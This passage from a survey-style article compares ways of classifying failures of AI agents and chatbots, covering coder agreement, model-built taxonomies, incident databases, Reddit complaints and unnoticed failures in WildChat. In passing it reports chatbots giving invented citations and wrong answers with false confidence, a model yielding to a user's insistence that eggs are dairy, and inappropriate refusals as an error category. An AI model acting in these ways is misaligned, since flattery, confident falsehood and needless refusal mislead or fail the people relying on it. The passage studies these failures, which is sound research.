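| The agent does not query a faulty request | Under-specified user intent, if a detail is missing | Reasoning |

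Barke and colleagues want to explain why a run failed, so they include causes outside the agent. Benchek and colleagues leave out outages because they want to know what models do badly. MAST puts a failure to ask for clarification in yet another category, misalignment between agents, because its developers were studying how agents work together.

The deadline row shows an advantage of examining runs rather than finished texts. A run's log may show that the agent copied "30 June" into its notes, which would mean it saw the deadline but left it out of the finished text.

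In the accounting study, too, someone had to decide which error to label. In one task, a law firm had recorded $23,500 of contract lawyers' fees as an expense when they belonged in an account for costs advanced to clients. The model, Muse Spark 1.1, found the bills but never opened the document that governed how to treat them. It then took the account's zero balance as a sign that nothing needed correcting. Benchek and colleagues call the first error primary and the second secondary. A reader could fairly argue that the second was worse, because the account would have a zero balance if the fees had been recorded in the wrong place.

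For the main analysis, a language model categorised 74 failures by the three best models. Reasoning failures were the largest group for each model, at 59 to 79 per cent, and no failure involved tool use. None went into "other valid failure" either, but this is weak evidence of good coverage, because one subclass, "non-numeric reasoning failure", covers any faulty inference from information that isn't numerical. That subclass accounted for 22 of the 74 failures, and a labeller with such a broad category available will seldom need "other".

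Benchek and colleagues report strong agreement among three experts on whether an answer met each item on a marking scheme, but this doesn't show whether the experts would have assigned the same failure categories.

### Agreement beyond chance

Cohen's kappa compares how often two coders agree with how often they would agree by accident. If p₀ is the share of cases on which they agree and pₑ is the share expected by chance, then

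κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

An example with real numbers comes from Li and colleagues. They have their own classification, with 65 types of failure, and wanted to know how many of their GitHub failures MAST could express. They answered this in two ways for a random sample of 50. One was to match each of their 65 types to a MAST mode, where there was one, and read off the result. The other was to inspect each failure individually. The totals they report fix every number in this table:

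| | Matching: fits MAST | Matching: does not fit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection: fits MAST | 7 | 4 | 11 |
| Inspection: does not fit | 10 | 29 | 39 |
| Total | 17 | 33 | 50 |

The two methods agree on 7 + 29 = 36 failures, or 72 per cent. But both answer "does not fit" most of the time, so they would often agree even if they had nothing to do with each other. By chance, both would say "fits" with probability 11/50 × 17/50 = 0.07, and both would say "does not fit" with probability 39/50 × 33/50 = 0.51. So pₑ is 0.59, and

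κ = (0.72 − 0.59) / (1 − 0.59) = 0.32

Agreement of 72 per cent is only about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Deciding whether a failure fits a classification takes judgement, and careful methods can produce different results.

Kappa needs two coders and one label per case, so researchers with other designs adapt or replace it. Barke and colleagues had three coders and averaged the kappas for each pair (0.93, 0.87 and 0.90). Pitre and colleagues allowed several labels per run and used the Jaccard index, which is the number of labels two coders share divided by the number that either used. They report 0.82 for broad categories and 0.73 for narrow ones. Kappa also depends on how common each category is, so values from different collections are hard to compare.

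Barke and colleagues measured agreement between coders on 30 runs, all from the three kinds of task that had shaped the categories. They later applied the finished list of categories to 45 runs from other collections, which is a fairer test of whether it transfers, but the kappa figures don't cover those runs.

Their automatic judge gives some idea of how much the written definitions convey to an outsider. Given the checklist and a log of rule violations, the judge, GPT-5, matched the human category in 46 to 66 per cent of runs in its best setting, depending on the kind of task. In the retail tasks, the coders' most common category was "under-specified user intent", which accounted for a third of the failures. The judge classified none of these correctly in the two settings that Barke and colleagues break down by category. It also had to find the critical step itself, so not all of its mistakes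 concern the categories. Still, the three coders evidently shared an understanding of that category that the checklist did not convey.

### What high agreement leaves open

Kappa measures whether coders put the same case in the same category. An unforeseen failure doesn't necessarily lower it, because coders may all put the case in the same nearest category, or all choose "other". Barke and colleagues noticed a version of this in their judge, which used "instruction or plan adherence failure" as a catch-all when it had the checklist but no log of violations.

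Annotators can agree closely on a classification that leaves out many failures. MAST's annotators reached a kappa of 0.88, yet Li and colleagues judged that 39 of their 50 GitHub failures could not be expressed in MAST at all. MAST may still be a good account of what it was made for, since Li and colleagues were comparing it with their own classification, and many GitHub reports concern tools and infrastructure, whereas MAST covers the behaviour of agents in teams. When Barke and colleagues ran their system on 1,022 of MAST's own traces, only 7.6 per cent received a label that has no counterpart in MAST. How much MAST leaves out depends on where the failures come from, and the original kappa could not have shown this.

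Agreement also does not show that categories correspond to causes. If coders sorted failed runs by day of the week, they would agree perfectly and every run would fit exactly one category, but an engineer would learn nothing about what to repair. Real categories are more informative, but failures with the same visible symptom can still have different causes. Li and colleagues describe an agent that keeps retrying a failed request. If the agent is ignoring an error message, the remedy is to change the agent, but if the request is valid and the outside service has changed, the remedy is to update the connection. Li and colleagues therefore code responsibility separately from the type of failure.

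Changing something and running the task again gives better evidence about causes. *MASIF* mentions DoVer, a system that does this by generating hypotheses about what went wrong in a run, intervening in the run based on them, and recording whether the outcome changes. In the Calder Bay case, this would mean correcting the date at step 5 and seeing whether the application arrived on time.

### When the order of the rules decides the label

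A small study of compressed models shows how a classification can be perfectly repeatable and still leave the labels in doubt. Prejzner (2026), in *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not*, tested three Polish language models as agents. Quantization means storing a model's parameters with fewer bits so that it runs on cheaper hardware, and Prejzner compared six levels, from 8 bits down to 2. On 25 tasks that involved arithmetic, a program sorted the failures by checking these rules in order and stopping at the first that applied:

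1. If the final answer is wrong, it is an arithmetic failure (or, if the number is close enough, a rounding artefact).
2. If a message is malformed, it is a protocol failure.
3. If the final answer is missing, or a tool call is out of order or unexpected, it is a "tool fixation" failure.
4. Anything else is "other".

Many failures met more than one condition, so their label depended on which rule came first. Llama-PLLuM-8B failed 140 times across the six levels, and the program labelled 130 of these failures as arithmetic. But only 39 of the 140 met only one condition. In 90 cases the model had both given a wrong answer and mishandled its tools, and the program assigned a label before it checked for tool errors. If Prejzner's program had checked the rules in reverse order, 101 of the 140 labels (72 per cent) would have changed, and PLLuM's main weakness would have appeared to be tool use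 rather than arithmetic.

Another of the models, Bielik-Minitron-7B, shows how one defect can trigger two rules. At 8 bits it often wrote the name of a tool where the phrase for "call a tool" belonged. The program that ran the tools rejected the message as malformed, so the tool never ran and a required call was also missing from the sequence. Of the model's 21 failures at this level, just one triggered only one rule.

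The rule order happened to give what seems to be the right label here, a protocol failure. Prejzner acknowledges that the classifier contained no evidence for this choice. The evidence came from reading the raw messages and from a repair. On one group of tasks, all six attempts had failed because of this defect, and five passed after a program corrected the malformed messages. The test is small, since the six attempts involved only three different prompts, but it addresses the cause directly.

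Prejzner also rewrote the classifier from its description and got exactly the same counts. Two people who followed its rules would have a kappa of 1. The categories are exclusive, because the program stops at the first match, and "other" was empty for every model at every level. Most of PLLuM's labels nevertheless depend on the order of the rules, even though the classification does extremely well on the usual checks. Prejzner therefore describes that model by counting every error tag, regardless of which rule came first. Other researchers could similarly report how many of their labels would stay the same under a different order of precedence.

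### Scoring a classification on several properties

If agreement is not enough, one might score the other properties separately. Zou, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Classification Taxonomy for Grammatical Errors*, did this for mistakes by people learning English. They took 487 sentences with one error each, labelled every error under four published classifications, and scored each classification in four ways:

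- Exclusivity: a language model names the three most likely categories for an error and gives its confidence in each. The score is 1 if it is confident of only one, 0.5 if it is confident of two, and 0 if it is confident of all three. The average over all errors is the classification's score.
- Coverage: the share of errors that fit a named category, not "other".
- Balance: the entropy of the categories divided by the maximum possible, so that 1 means every category is equally common.
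- Usability: how well language models assign the correct categories, and how well three human annotators agree.

The scores that rely on language models are averages over four of them:

| Classification from | Exclusivity | Coverage | Balance | Models' accuracy (micro F1) | Human agreement (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.71 |
| 1974 | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
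| 2017 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| 2023 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.73 |

The 1974 classification is the clearest example of coders agreeing even though the categories cover few of the errors. Its kappa of 0.63 is within the range that Li and colleagues reached for agent failures, but 84 per cent of the errors fit none of its named categories. The ranking of the two newest classifications depends on the measure. The 2017 classification covers more errors and produces more agreement among people, while the 2023 classification has clearer boundaries between categories, at least for language models.

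The exclusivity score varies greatly with the judging model. For the 1974 classification, it ranges from 0.10 with Mistral 7B to 0.77 with Llama 3 8B. A model that assigns high confidence to everything will make any set of categories seem to overlap, so the score partly measures the model. Prejzner's test of reversing the rules avoids this weakness, but it works only where coders have recorded every condition that a failure meets.

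It is also doubtful that balance makes a classification better. The failures themselves may be unevenly distributed, though Zou and colleagues argue that a few dominant categories can overshadow rarer errors that teachers care about. In the accounting study, two of the 39 subclasses contained just over half of the 74 failures, and 28 contained none. Splitting the two large subclasses and deleting the empty ones could raise the balance score. Splitting might help engineers if the parts have different remedies, but deleting the empty subclasses for tool use would only leave later tool-use failures without a category.

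## Classifications built by language models

Experts spent many hours reading to build the classifications of agent failures described so far, which limits how many failures a classification can be based on. In *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026) wanted to explain why 83 language models fail on 35 sets of test questions. They sampled a tenth of the wrong answers, which still left about 7,000. A language model analysed and sorted these in about three hours, while one person would need almost 600 hours to read them at five minutes each.

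A list written in advance, such as MAST with its 14 modes, also misses failures specific to one kind of task. Some of MAST's developers now make this argument in *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026). They give the example of a programming agent that takes the best-looking option at each step when the problem requires combining solutions to smaller problems, a failure that no general list of agent failures would contain.

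### From single errors to categories

ErrorMap, the method of Ashury-Tahan's team, first has a model analyse each wrong answer separately. The model receives the question, the wrong answer, a reference answer if there is one, and up to three correct answers from other models. It then works through four steps:

1. It lists what a correct answer requires, such as a fact, a formula or a step in the reasoning.
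2. It checks the wrong answer against each requirement and quotes the evidence.
3. It identifies the first major error.
4. It summarises that error and gives it a short title in its own words.

GPT-4o was asked what the drug Tasmar contains. It named the active ingredient and explained what the drug treats, but left out the 13 inactive ingredients listed in the reference answer. The analysing model labelled this "Omission of Required Ingredient List".

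The second stage uses only these titles and how often each occurs. A model reads a batch of up to 500 titles and proposes categories, each with a name and a description. It revises the list after each further batch and reviews the final version for overlaps. It then assigns each title to the category that fits best. The same procedure can divide each category into subcategories, and those into smaller ones.

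Several of these choices restrict what the list can contain. The model records only the first major error, so an output with four failures contributes one. From the water summary it would probably record the 81, so the missing deadline would not reach the second stage. The instructions also cap the list at 25 categories, forbid vague ones such as "Other", and let the model ignore ambiguous titles. Once the list is fixed, the model may still answer "Other" when it assigns titles.

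### The seventeen categories of ErrorAtlas

ErrorAtlas is the list that this method produced from the 7,000 wrong answers, using the openly available model gpt-oss-120b.

| Category | What goes wrong | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Missing required element | The answer lacks something the task demands | 15.6% |
| Specification misinterpretation | The model misunderstands the task | 11.5% |
| Logical reasoning error | An inference is faulty | 9.1% |
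| Incorrect identification | The model mislabels a thing or concept | 9.0% |
| Computation error | A calculation is wrong | 8.5% |
| Output formatting error | The answer breaks a rule of layout or structure | 7.7% |
| Irrelevant or extraneous content | The answer contains unneeded material | 7.1% |
| Factual error | A fact is wrong or invented | 5.7% |
| Incomplete reasoning | A necessary explanation or proof step is missing | 5.0% |
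| Counting or enumeration error | The model counts too many or too few cases | 4.7% |
| Answer selection error | The model picks the wrong option | 4.4% |
| Naming or symbol error | A function, variable or symbol has the wrong name | 3.2% |
| Tool or API usage error | The model misuses a software tool | 2.8% |
| Unit conversion error | A conversion between units is wrong | 1.8% |
| Inappropriate refusal | The model refuses without good reason | 1.4% |
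| False positive detection | The model reports an error that does not exist | 1.0% |
| Error detection failure | The model misses an error that does exist | 0.7% |
| "Other" and "hard to analyze" | | 1.0% |

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues argue that researchers have paid too little attention to the two largest categories. But the ranking of categories by size depends on the tests. On three difficult sets of reasoning questions, logical errors made up 35 per cent of failures and missing elements only 8 per cent.

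They report observing no overlap between the categories, but some overlap at the lower levels of the list. "Missing required element" and "answer selection error" each include failures to match a solution to an answer option. "Inappropriate refusal" includes failures to refuse, which is the opposite mistake. Individual cases can also be hard to place. In one, a model had to find all the ways to write 2001 as a sum of three positive cubes. It found all three orderings of 10, 10 and 1 but gave only one in its final answer. The researchers present this as a missing element, though it could also be an answer selection error.

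Another model, Qwen2.5-72B, checked a sample of the assignments. For each error, it chose between the assigned category and one random alternative, and it picked the assigned category 92 per cent of the time. Guessing would score 50 per cent, and a random alternative is usually easy to reject, so this result does not measure how often the method confuses similar categories such as "missing required element" and "incomplete reasoning".

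The researchers put coverage at 95.2 per cent. For most of the remaining errors, the model did propose a category, but the researchers left it out of the final list as rare or uninformative. They also state that only one error went into "other", but their table of frequencies gives that category 0.8 per cent, or more than 50 errors.

### A separate list for each system

Cemri and colleagues build a new list for each agent system from the logs of its own runs. Their method, AdaMAST, fixes only three broad groups, which correspond to what an engineer would change: the software around the agents, the role of a particular agent, or the system's knowledge of the subject. Models do the rest:

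1. They study the subject and work out what role each agent plays.
2. They propose failure modes, called codes, within each group and keep those that the logs support.
3. They merge duplicates, check that each code is in the right group and look for gaps.
4. Four model annotators label five new logs with the list. The method accepts the list if their average kappa for the three broad groups reaches 0.75 and coverage reaches 0.70. Otherwise it merges, adds or redefines codes and tries again, for up to five rounds.

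Passing the last step shows that annotators can apply the list consistently, but its codes could still be wrong, as Cemri and colleagues acknowledge. The threshold for coverage is also low. If coverage means the share of failures that fit some code, a list could be accepted even though 30 per cent of failures fit none of its codes.

One of their lists classifies the failures of a system that answers questions from TheoremQA, a collection of university-level mathematics problems. The list has 13 codes, four for the software and nine for the subject. None concern roles, because the system's agents are not specialised enough to have distinct ones. The most frequent code is "premature reasoning truncation", in which the system stops partway through a derivation and gives an intermediate quantity as its answer. Other common codes concern units, numerical precision and running out of room for text.

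Across six domains, lists for two different domains shared on average only 14 per cent of their combined codes, or 50 per cent when the researchers compared only broad families of failure. This supports making a separate list for each domain. But two lists made independently for the same domain would also differ, and without knowing by how much, the 14 per cent is hard to interpret.

To test whether the lists were useful, the researchers gave them to a program that repeatedly rewrites an agent system's code to improve its score. For comparison, they also gave the program free-text criticism of the system's failures. In a second test, agents that repair software paused to check their work so far against a list.

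| Task | No feedback | Free text | MAST | Own list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TheoremQA (30 problems, average of four runs) | 39.0% | 60.0% | – | 65.0% |
| Olympiad problems (655, one run) | 84.6% | 87.9% | 89.5% | 91.9% |
| Software repair with SWE-agent (50 tasks, one run) | 50% | 60% | 68% | 70% |
| Software repair with Claude Code (50 tasks, average of three runs) | 64.0% | – | 67.3% | 70.7% |

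Systems with their own list did best on every task, but some of the margins were tiny. With SWE-agent, the tailored list solved one more task than MAST. On TheoremQA, it led free text by one problem in three of the four runs and by three problems in the other. The form of the feedback may not matter much. In another TheoremQA test, the program averaged 56.7 per cent with codes and 61.1 per cent with the same diagnosis in ordinary prose, a difference that could be due to chance. Cemri and colleagues' main argument for codes is therefore that engineers can make a list once and reuse it.

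A list of this kind also goes out of date as the system it describes changes. In the rewrites for the olympiad problems, 12 of the 28 codes had stopped appearing by the 92nd version. The method revised the list three times during these rewrites, partly to add failures that the new designs introduced.

### Growing a list and merging it

Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Jury*, classified mistakes in the written reasoning of three models on the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. A jury of four other models read each solution and described its flawed steps. A single model then turned the descriptions into a classification in three passes:

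- Grow: the model reads the descriptions in batches. It must keep every existing category word for word, and may add a new one only when a mistake fits none of them.
- Consolidate: it merges categories that are nearly the same and freezes the list.
- Assign: it gives each mistake one of the frozen labels and retries any that it missed until all have one.

This produced eight categories with 56 subcategories, from "sign error" to "degenerate or garbled output". ErrorMap lets the model rewrite its categories after each batch, but here the early ones stay unchanged until the merge, so a broad category from the first batch can absorb later mistakes that might have fit better in a separate category. In the last pass, the model keeps trying until every mistake has a label, so full coverage is guaranteed and is not evidence that the labels fit.

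Wang and colleagues then applied the list to a fourth model, Nemotron 3 Super. Its 3,384 mistakes fell into 54 of the 56 subcategories, and only 35 mistakes were put in subcategories with "other" in the name. But 27 per cent were put in one subcategory, "extended reasoning on an uncorrected false premise", which describes what the model did after it had gone wrong. The false premise might have been a miscalculation or a misread condition, and both have their own subcategories, so many of these mistakes could arguably go elsewhere.

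The jury also found about one mistake per solution among those with a correct final answer. ErrorMap would miss nearly all of these mistakes because it analyzes only answers that scored badly.

### Running the method again

Wang and colleagues warn that a rerun can give slightly different labels and counts, because the model chooses its words partly at random. They offer their list as a demonstration rather than a standard.

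Ashury-Tahan's team built ErrorAtlas twice more to measure how changes in the setup affected its categories. One rerun used reworded instructions and a larger sample. Its list had counterparts for 15 of the original 17 categories. It lacked the two about detecting errors and added "domain knowledge misapplication" and "empty response". The other rerun used a smaller model and half the original sample. Its list had counterparts for only nine of the original categories, and none for factual errors, irrelevant content or tool use.

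The researchers matched the lists by hand and accepted loose matches, such as "naming or symbol error" with "data retrieval or lookup error". They consider the method robust because the first rerun lost only rare categories. That is reasonable if the aim is to find the most common failures, but less so if the aim is a complete list, because which rare failures get a category seems to depend on the run.

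The variation begins with the analysis of single errors. When the researchers reworded the instructions for that stage, the model often gave the same error a different title. In 45 of the 100 pairs of titles they read, one title covered part of what the other described. In 30 pairs, the titles differed in how specific they were, and in the remaining 25, the titles named different errors.

AdaMAST's lists also depend on how many logs the models are given. For TheoremQA, 5 logs produced 13 codes, 10 produced 17, 20 produced 16 and 40 produced 21, so the number of codes had not clearly levelled off.

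### Typical flaws

People also classify the same material differently, so it helps to compare models with experts on one task. In *TaxoBench*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) collected 72 highly cited surveys of research on language models, each with an expert classification of the papers it covers. They then gave models the same papers, 3,815 in all, and asked them to build their own classifications.

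The models' classifications were too shallow. Experts used 4.9 levels on average, while the averages for 70 sets of model-made classifications ranged from 3.0 to 4.0. Some models also divided the papers too finely. GPT-5.6 Sol made 28 bottom-level categories per survey, twice as many as the experts, and 44 per cent of them contained a single paper. Gemini 3.1 Pro made only 11. When told to match the experts' depth, GPT-5 did so, but two-thirds of its categories then contained a single paper.

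GPT-4o also looked for specific flaws in 1,000 model-made classifications. For two of the flaws, the researchers ran a different automated test on the experts' work:

| Flaw | Models | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Main branches are missing | 77.5% | – |
| Neighbouring categories overlap | 75.9% | 80.6% |
| Neighbouring categories follow different principles | 66.0% | – |
| Categories are not exclusive and exhaustive | 51.2% | – |
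| Some branches are far larger than others | 83.4% | 63.9% |

Overlap evidently does not distinguish models from experts, and Zhang and colleagues treat all five rates as weak or unusable evidence. The finding about depth is more reliable because counting levels doesn't require a judge.

Categories in a list of failures also overlap when the list mixes principles of classification, so ErrorMap instructs the model to name the type of mistake and not its subject. For example, the model should write "factual error" instead of "incorrect anatomical knowledge".

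Two people also classified the papers from ten of the surveys without seeing the experts' versions. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is identical, their groupings of papers scored only 0.23 for agreement with each other, while the best models scored 0.36 for agreement with the experts. The people named and arranged the categories above each paper much more like the experts did, scoring 54 per cent against the models' 28. Most of the models' shortfall came from using different categories rather than from putting papers in the wrong ones. This could matter a good deal when classifying failures, because engineers choose a remedy partly by the name of the category.

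### When models judge models

In all three classifications of failures, models judged the errors of other models, and sometimes their own:

| | Made the errors | Named the categories | Checked the categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashury-Tahan and colleagues | 83 models | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen2.5-72B, with some comparisons by people |
| Cemri and colleagues (mathematics tests) | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5.4 mini | Four model annotators |
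| Wang and colleagues | Three models, including gpt-oss-120b | A single model | Nobody |

The main danger is that the judge model has learned the same falsehood that caused the error, and so misses it. Reference answers reduce this risk because they show that an answer is wrong even if the judge would have accepted it, but the judge still has to determine why it is wrong.

Models may also be biased towards failures that appear in their instructions or that they suggest at the start. ErrorMap's instructions use "Factual Error" as a sample category, and ErrorAtlas contains a category with that name. AdaMAST's models suggest typical software and subject failures before looking for evidence in individual logs. They drop any that the logs do not support, but may overlook failures they did not suggest.

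Ashury-Tahan and colleagues concede that their approach is "somewhat circular", but argue that checking an analysis is generally, though perhaps not always, easier than producing one.

The evidence that unrelated models make better judges than copies of one model is mixed. Wang and colleagues tested juries on mathematical solutions in which people had marked the faulty steps. Three copies of gpt-oss-120b scored 82 out of 100, and juries of different models scored between 80 and 84. Cemri's team compared a mixed panel of models and a panel of four copies of GPT-5.4 with human experts. The mixed panel agreed with the experts more closely when one annotator was enough to report a failure (a kappa of 0.68 against 0.63), but the copies did better when two annotators had to agree (0.63 against 0.50).

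Those experts were four software engineers who had labelled 117 agent runs with a hand-made list of 20 categories. Cemri and colleagues produced a machine-made list for the same runs without using the engineers' labels, and had the mixed panel apply each list in turn. To compare the results, they grouped all the categories into reasoning, planning and system failures. The panel's agreement with the engineers, measured by kappa, was 0.68 using the machine-made list and 0.52 using the hand-made one.

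This is the best human evidence for any of the three methods, but it covers only broad areas. For the 20 specific categories, kappa was about 0.34 even after the annotators had cited evidence and discussed their labels. The annotators were also models, and may apply definitions written by a model more easily.

ErrorMap reports a smaller check of this kind. MMLU-Pro, which introduced a multiple-choice test, had sorted GPT-4o's errors by hand, and ErrorMap's five categories gave a similar distribution. But the manual sorting put 10 per cent of the errors in "other", a category that ErrorMap's instructions forbid. The model may have found the right categories for errors that people could not place, or it may have put them in categories that did not fit. Someone would have to reread the errors to tell which.

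A diagnosis can also be tested without relying on anyone's opinion of it, by checking whether it helps a model correct its mistakes. Wang and colleagues asked Nemotron 3 Super to redo 877 solutions in which the jury had found mistakes. It got 71 per cent right when given only the locations of the mistakes, and 76 per cent when also given the jury's descriptions and severity ratings. The descriptions therefore seem to contain useful information, but the experiment did not test the categories that a model later built from such descriptions.

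## Observing deployed systems: incidents, complaints and unnoticed failures

Most of the failures described so far came from researchers' tests. Once a system is in public use, researchers can also look for failures in news reports, users' complaints and conversation logs. Suppose a Calder Bay resident relies on the summary that left out the deadline, applies in July and has to pay for new pipes. The conversation log would contain the faulty summary but no objection to it, because the resident did not yet know about the deadline. The resident might complain weeks later if they worked out that the summary was to blame. News outlets would probably report the problem only if it affected many households.

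### Incidents in the news

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, studied failures that had become public. They combined two databases of AI incidents whose entries people submit and review by hand, and kept the 499 incidents in which generative AI was at fault. For each incident, two researchers recorded the type of output, whom it harmed, up to two harms, and every contributing failure mode. They practised on a tenth of the incidents, coded the rest independently, and discussed each disagreement until they agreed.

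When a report did not establish whether anyone had come to harm, the researchers assumed that someone had. For example, a chatbot convinced its user to have a dog put down, and they coded the incident as if the decision had been wrong.

They began with an existing list of engineering failures, but many incidents arose from the way people used a system, so they added categories for these. The final list has 14 failure modes, grouped by the stage at which they arise. An incident can have more than one failure mode, so the counts for the modes add up to more than the 499 incidents.

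| Stage | Failure modes and number of incidents | Incidents in group |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Problematic data collection and use (86), poor training data (25), resource demands (3) | 112 |
| Development and evaluation | Hallucination (56), breach of contextual norms (36), weakness against adversarial prompts (19), failed safety guardrails (13), failure of common sense (2) | 118 |
| Release | Use that the developer did not anticipate (6), lack of transparency about what the model can do (3) | 9 |
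| Use | Malicious use (198), undisclosed or unwelcome use (80), improper use (23), contested use (7) | 301 |

Failures of use occurred in 60 per cent of the incidents, and malicious use alone in 40 per cent. Many of the malicious cases involved deepfakes, such as imitations of executives used to defraud companies, or sexual images of people who had not consented. Most incidents harmed people who were not using the system. When users were harmed, the most common failure mode was hallucination.

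This list covers more than failures of output. In many cases of malicious use, the system gave its user what the user wanted, so the output is a failure only by a standard that protects other people. The categories that annotators apply to texts in the laboratory are not meant for such cases. The list's category of contested use includes false accusations that a student cheated with AI, where there may be no AI output at all. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues can include these cases because they define a failure mode as any way in which a system, its makers, its users or society brings risk or harm to someone.

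The incidents also provide little evidence about causes. The preprint by Li, Bickersteth and colleagues described most incidents as "caused by" problems of use, but the published version uses the safer "associated with". For example, when lawyers presented invented material in court, the researchers recorded both hallucination and improper use, because the model had made up the material and the lawyers had not checked it.

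It is also unclear how far the pattern is specific to generative AI. An earlier analysis of 639 incidents involving AI of all kinds found that most harmed the person using the system and were not malicious. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues attribute the contrast to the difference between generative and traditional AI. That is plausible, but the earlier researchers used language models to classify the incidents, so their method may explain some of the contrast.

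### From a harm to a database entry

A failure has to pass several filters before it appears in such a database. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes four of them:

1. The harm occurs and someone can detect it.
2. Someone recognises it as a failure of AI.
3. Word of it reaches a person who reports it.
4. The database picks up the report.

The biases at these four stages multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a deepfake of a politician has an 80 per cent chance of passing each stage and a missing deadline has a 20 per cent chance. About 41 per cent of the deepfakes would reach the database, but only 0.16 per cent of the missing deadlines. If the two failures were equally common, the database would contain 256 deepfakes for every missing deadline.

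According to the framework, the incidents most likely to be recorded are sudden, dramatic and clearly caused by AI, and their victims are vocal, speak English and have resources. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which analyses 1,901 incidents, adds that databases over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies because they rely on media coverage. The paper links OpenAI to more incidents than any listed company it studied except Alphabet. The counts alone cannot separate how often a company's systems fail from how closely journalists follow it.

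Incident databases rarely record slow harms. Both databases in the study of 499 incidents define an incident as a single event, and one requires it to be "sudden", so a gradual loss of critical thinking among users would not qualify. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) identifies the same gap in 1,331 incidents involving children, because growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces an event that anyone could report. Every incident in that set came through a third party, such as a journalist or a regulator, and none includes a child's own account.

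Li, Bickersteth and colleagues point out that companies have little incentive to publish problems they find in testing, and that employees and students may hide unauthorised use of AI. The number of reported incidents in a category is therefore poor evidence of how common that failure is. But a single genuine incident shows that a failure mode exists, and some failure modes would have been hard to foresee in a laboratory. One harm the researchers had not found in earlier lists was the flooding of places meant for human work with AI output. Several magazines had received so many poor AI-written submissions that they stopped accepting work online.

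### What users complain about

Researchers can collect users' complaints directly, without relying on journalists to report them. In *Towards Trustworthy AI*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) collected discussions of seven chatbots from 51 communities on the forum site Reddit, from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to June 2025. Filtering left 4,438 posts and 48,797 comments. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, extracted each risk that a user mentioned, with a supporting quotation, and assigned it to one of seven categories. On 200 entries that people had also coded, it chose the same category as they did 87 per cent of the time.

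The categories come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. Each complaint goes under the characteristic that the chatbot seems to lack.

| Category | Share | Example from the posts |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | 58.4% | Testimony prepared with ChatGPT cites articles that do not exist |
| Accountable and transparent | 16.4% | A user can find no app icon for Gemini and has to open it from the app store |
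| Secure and resilient | 9.3% | Gemini agrees, if the user insists, that eggs are a dairy product |
| Safe | 6.4% | ChatGPT suggests disabling a security feature across a whole website |
| Fair | 4.5% | A person with cancer feels that ChatGPT blames their diet and lack of exercise |
| Privacy-enhanced | 3.9% | A user cannot delete what Gemini has stored about them |
| Explainable and interpretable | 1.2% | A user suspects that most people want summaries, not a model's full reasoning |

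The first category combines invented facts, inconsistent performance and misunderstood requests, which most classifications of output errors would separate. Some assignments are also debatable. The researchers treat the eggs example as a security problem because the user manipulated the model, but the result is a false statement, which could equally count as a reliability problem. The last example in the table is hardly a complaint.

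The seven categories cover every mention, but only because the instructions allowed no other answer. The model also gave more specific descriptions of the risks, with nearly 26,000 different ones among about 32,000 mentions, and the researchers later grouped these into themes.

The shares depend on what users can notice. A wrong answer or an outage is obvious to anyone who needed the chatbot to work. Unfair treatment is harder to recognise, because users don't see the answers that other people get. Li, Ma and colleagues similarly conclude that failures of privacy and explainability are often too subtle for users to notice. The 1.2 per cent for explainability may also be low because many users did not seem to care how a model reached an answer they found useful.

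Using Reddit posts biases the sample further. Reddit users are not typical of chatbot users, and older people and non-English speakers are probably under-represented. The software that collected the posts returned only the top-ranked ones for each search, which favours complaints that other users found interesting or funny.

Complaints do include failures that don't appear in any single conversation. Users wrote about unpredictable costs and unanswered support emails. One compared an update that changed a chatbot's personality to watching a friend being "slowly lobotomized". Each conversation after the update might look normal to an annotator who didn't know the earlier version.

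### Failures that nobody mentioned

Many failures produce neither a news story nor a complaint. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, looked for such failures in WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Users got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for letting researchers publish their conversations without identifying details. Potts and Sudhof call a failure "invisible" if something went wrong and the user gave no overt sign of it, such as a correction, an expression of frustration or a repeated request.

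For the paper, whose first version appeared in March 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tagged each of 168,563 conversations with signals such as "false confidence" or "repetition". It tagged 29,640 (18 per cent) as failing to meet the user's goal. In 78 per cent of these failures, it detected no overt sign that the user had noticed.

For a revised version, Potts and Sudhof used 100,000 conversations and a new two-stage procedure. Several models first tagged the signals, and a final model used the tags to determine whether each conversation had failed and whether the failure was visible. It classified 62,557 conversations as failures. Of these, 79 per cent were invisible, 12 per cent were visible and 9 per cent were mixed, meaning that the user objected to one problem and missed another.

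The share of invisible failures hardly changed, but the overall failure rate more than tripled, from 18 to 63 per cent. The conversations came from the same collection, so the most likely explanation is that the new procedure counted smaller problems as failures. Neither rate measures how often ChatGPT failed by its users' own standards.

Potts and Sudhof sort the invisible failures into eight patterns, which they call archetypes. A conversation can belong to more than one.

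| Archetype | What happens |
|---|---|
| The confidence trap | The model gives wrong information with unjustified certainty, and the user accepts it |
| The silent mismatch | The model pursues a different goal from the user's, but plausibly enough that neither remarks on it |
| The drift | The conversation loses its connection to the user's original goal, gradually or suddenly |
| The death spiral | The user keeps asking or correcting, and the model keeps giving much the same answer |
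| The contradiction unravel | The model contradicts what it said earlier without acknowledging the change |
| The walkaway | The user leaves with the problem unresolved and does not say that anything is wrong |
| The partial recovery | The model or the user notices a failure and corrects it, but only in part |
| The mystery failure | The user does not reach the goal, and none of the other patterns explains why |

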